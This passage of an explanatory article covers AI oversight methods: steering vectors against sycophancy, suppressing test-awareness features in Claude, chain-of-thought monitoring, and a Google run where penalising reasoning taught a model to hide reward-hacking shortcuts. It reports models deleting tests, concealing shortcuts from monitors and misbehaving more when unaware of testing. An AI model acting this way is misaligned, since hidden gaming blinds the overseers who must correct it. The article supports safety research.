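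Barez and colleagues illustrate the method with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A patient tells a medical model that she passed out for a few seconds, and the model advises her to go to hospital. She replies that it is overreacting and the cause is probably stress. The model then agrees with her, which could be fatal if she has a heart problem.

To correct this, developers write pairs of statements. One statement in a pair might be about standing by an assessment despite pushback because honest advice matters, and the other about changing an answer to please the user. The developers calculate the vector from the activations at the end of each statement and add it at every step of the model's replies. The model should then be more likely to repeat its advice about the hospital. The developers don't need to know how the model weighs symptoms or why it gave in.

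However, a vector may capture the wording of the examples instead of the general idea. Barez and colleagues report that vectors taken from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, although some studies have found that they carry over well. In the medical case, a vector made from firm first-person statements might do little when a patient expresses her doubts politely. It could also make the model's advice worse. If she replied that she had just given blood, the model should reconsider the likely cause, but steering might make it hold its position.

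Barez and colleagues recommend combining steering with other changes to a model, and warn that a steering vector that works in tests may worsen the model's answers to unfamiliar inputs. Developers should therefore test a steered model as if it were a new one, both on cases where the user is right and on cases where the user is wrong.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

Researchers can also change a model's activations to find out how much to trust a test. Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that suppressing features related to testing made the model misbehave somewhat more often. Suppressing a feature is like steering with a negative α.

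Awareness of being tested had probably been restraining the model, but changing activations can also damage a model, which might then behave badly for unrelated reasons. Researchers can check for this by suppressing unrelated features by the same amount. If misbehaviour rises only when they suppress the features about testing, general damage is a less likely cause. Unchanged behaviour would have been harder to interpret, because the model might have been safe or the researchers might have missed some of the places where it represented the test.

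This experiment depends more on correctly explaining what the model's features represent than a probe for cyberattacks does. Google's engineers can count a probe's mistakes on labelled prompts without knowing what it detects. Anthropic had no reliable list of the moments when Claude was treating a situation as a test, so the researchers had to judge what the features represented. If the features represented something else, such as fiction or suspicious requests in general, the experiment would still show that suppressing them changes Claude's behaviour, but not that the change came from reducing its awareness of tests.

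### Monitoring stated reasoning

When a model states its reasoning, a monitor can check text that people can also read. Suppose an AI agent is asked to repair a program that fails its tests, and writes that it will delete the tests because the repair is too difficult. A second language model reads this and raises an alarm. The same text serves as an explanation for the engineer on duty, who can see at once what the agent plans to do and stop it before it acts.

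Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called chain-of-thought monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety, because a monitor can look for an intent to misbehave before the model acts. They acknowledged that it would miss some misbehaviour, like every other known method of oversight, and recommended using it alongside the others. They also warned that the ability to monitor a model this way might be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their training decisions would affect it.

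Training can easily spoil this kind of monitoring, even if nobody intends it to. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns a high score more common. Suppose an honest attempt at a task scores 0.6 on average and a shortcut that fools the grader scores 1. The developers dislike the shortcut, so they take off 0.5 whenever the model's reasoning mentions it:

| What the model does | Task score | Penalty | Total |
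|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Before the developers added the penalty, a shortcut earned the same score whether or not the model mentioned it, so training didn't discourage the mention. With the penalty, honesty scores higher than a shortcut the model mentions, as the developers intended. But a shortcut it doesn't mention now scores highest, so training favours that. This can happen without the model planning any deception.

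### Google's training accident

This happened in the small Google training run described earlier, where the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. They cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

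Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the same run. If these signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would therefore have missed about four times as many shortcuts at the end as at the start, while the model seemed to be discussing shortcuts much less.

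The 61 percent fall in mentions of hacking was measured by counting related terms, so it exaggerates how much information the reasoning lost. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor would still have been useful.

In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it comes from a single comparison, and Google released neither model.

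The obvious precaution is not to reward or penalise the model's reasoning. Developers then have to tolerate reasoning that looks bad and fix the grader that rewards the shortcut. This takes more work than penalising a few words, but they can still use the reasoning to check whether the fix worked.

### Will stated reasoning stay informative?

Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough. In earlier research, OpenAI found that reasoning models had difficulty controlling their reasoning, even when told that someone was monitoring it. Larger models had more control, but control decreased with longer reasoning and further training. OpenAI concluded that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

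OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) is less reassuring. It measured two abilities that could make a model's stated reasoning less useful. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which would let a model leave out its steps. This ability improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text, and with some changes to their architecture. The second is the ability of a model to control its reasoning, which reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

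Companies can also release a model before anyone can measure how well it controls its reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its reasoning, the strongest of any model tested on the relevant benchmark as of October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not yet exist. Reasoning that looks innocent is less reassuring when a model has this ability, though the ability is not evidence that the model uses it to mislead anyone.

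Measurements by the British government support this. While testing new models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make models easy to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the government's AI Security Institute had expected in May.

If a monitor gets worse with each new model, a fall in the number of alarms poses a problem for a safety engineer, because it could mean that the new model behaves better or that its reasoning reveals less. To tell which, a company has to test the monitor on known examples of misbehaviour by the new model and count how many the monitor still catches.
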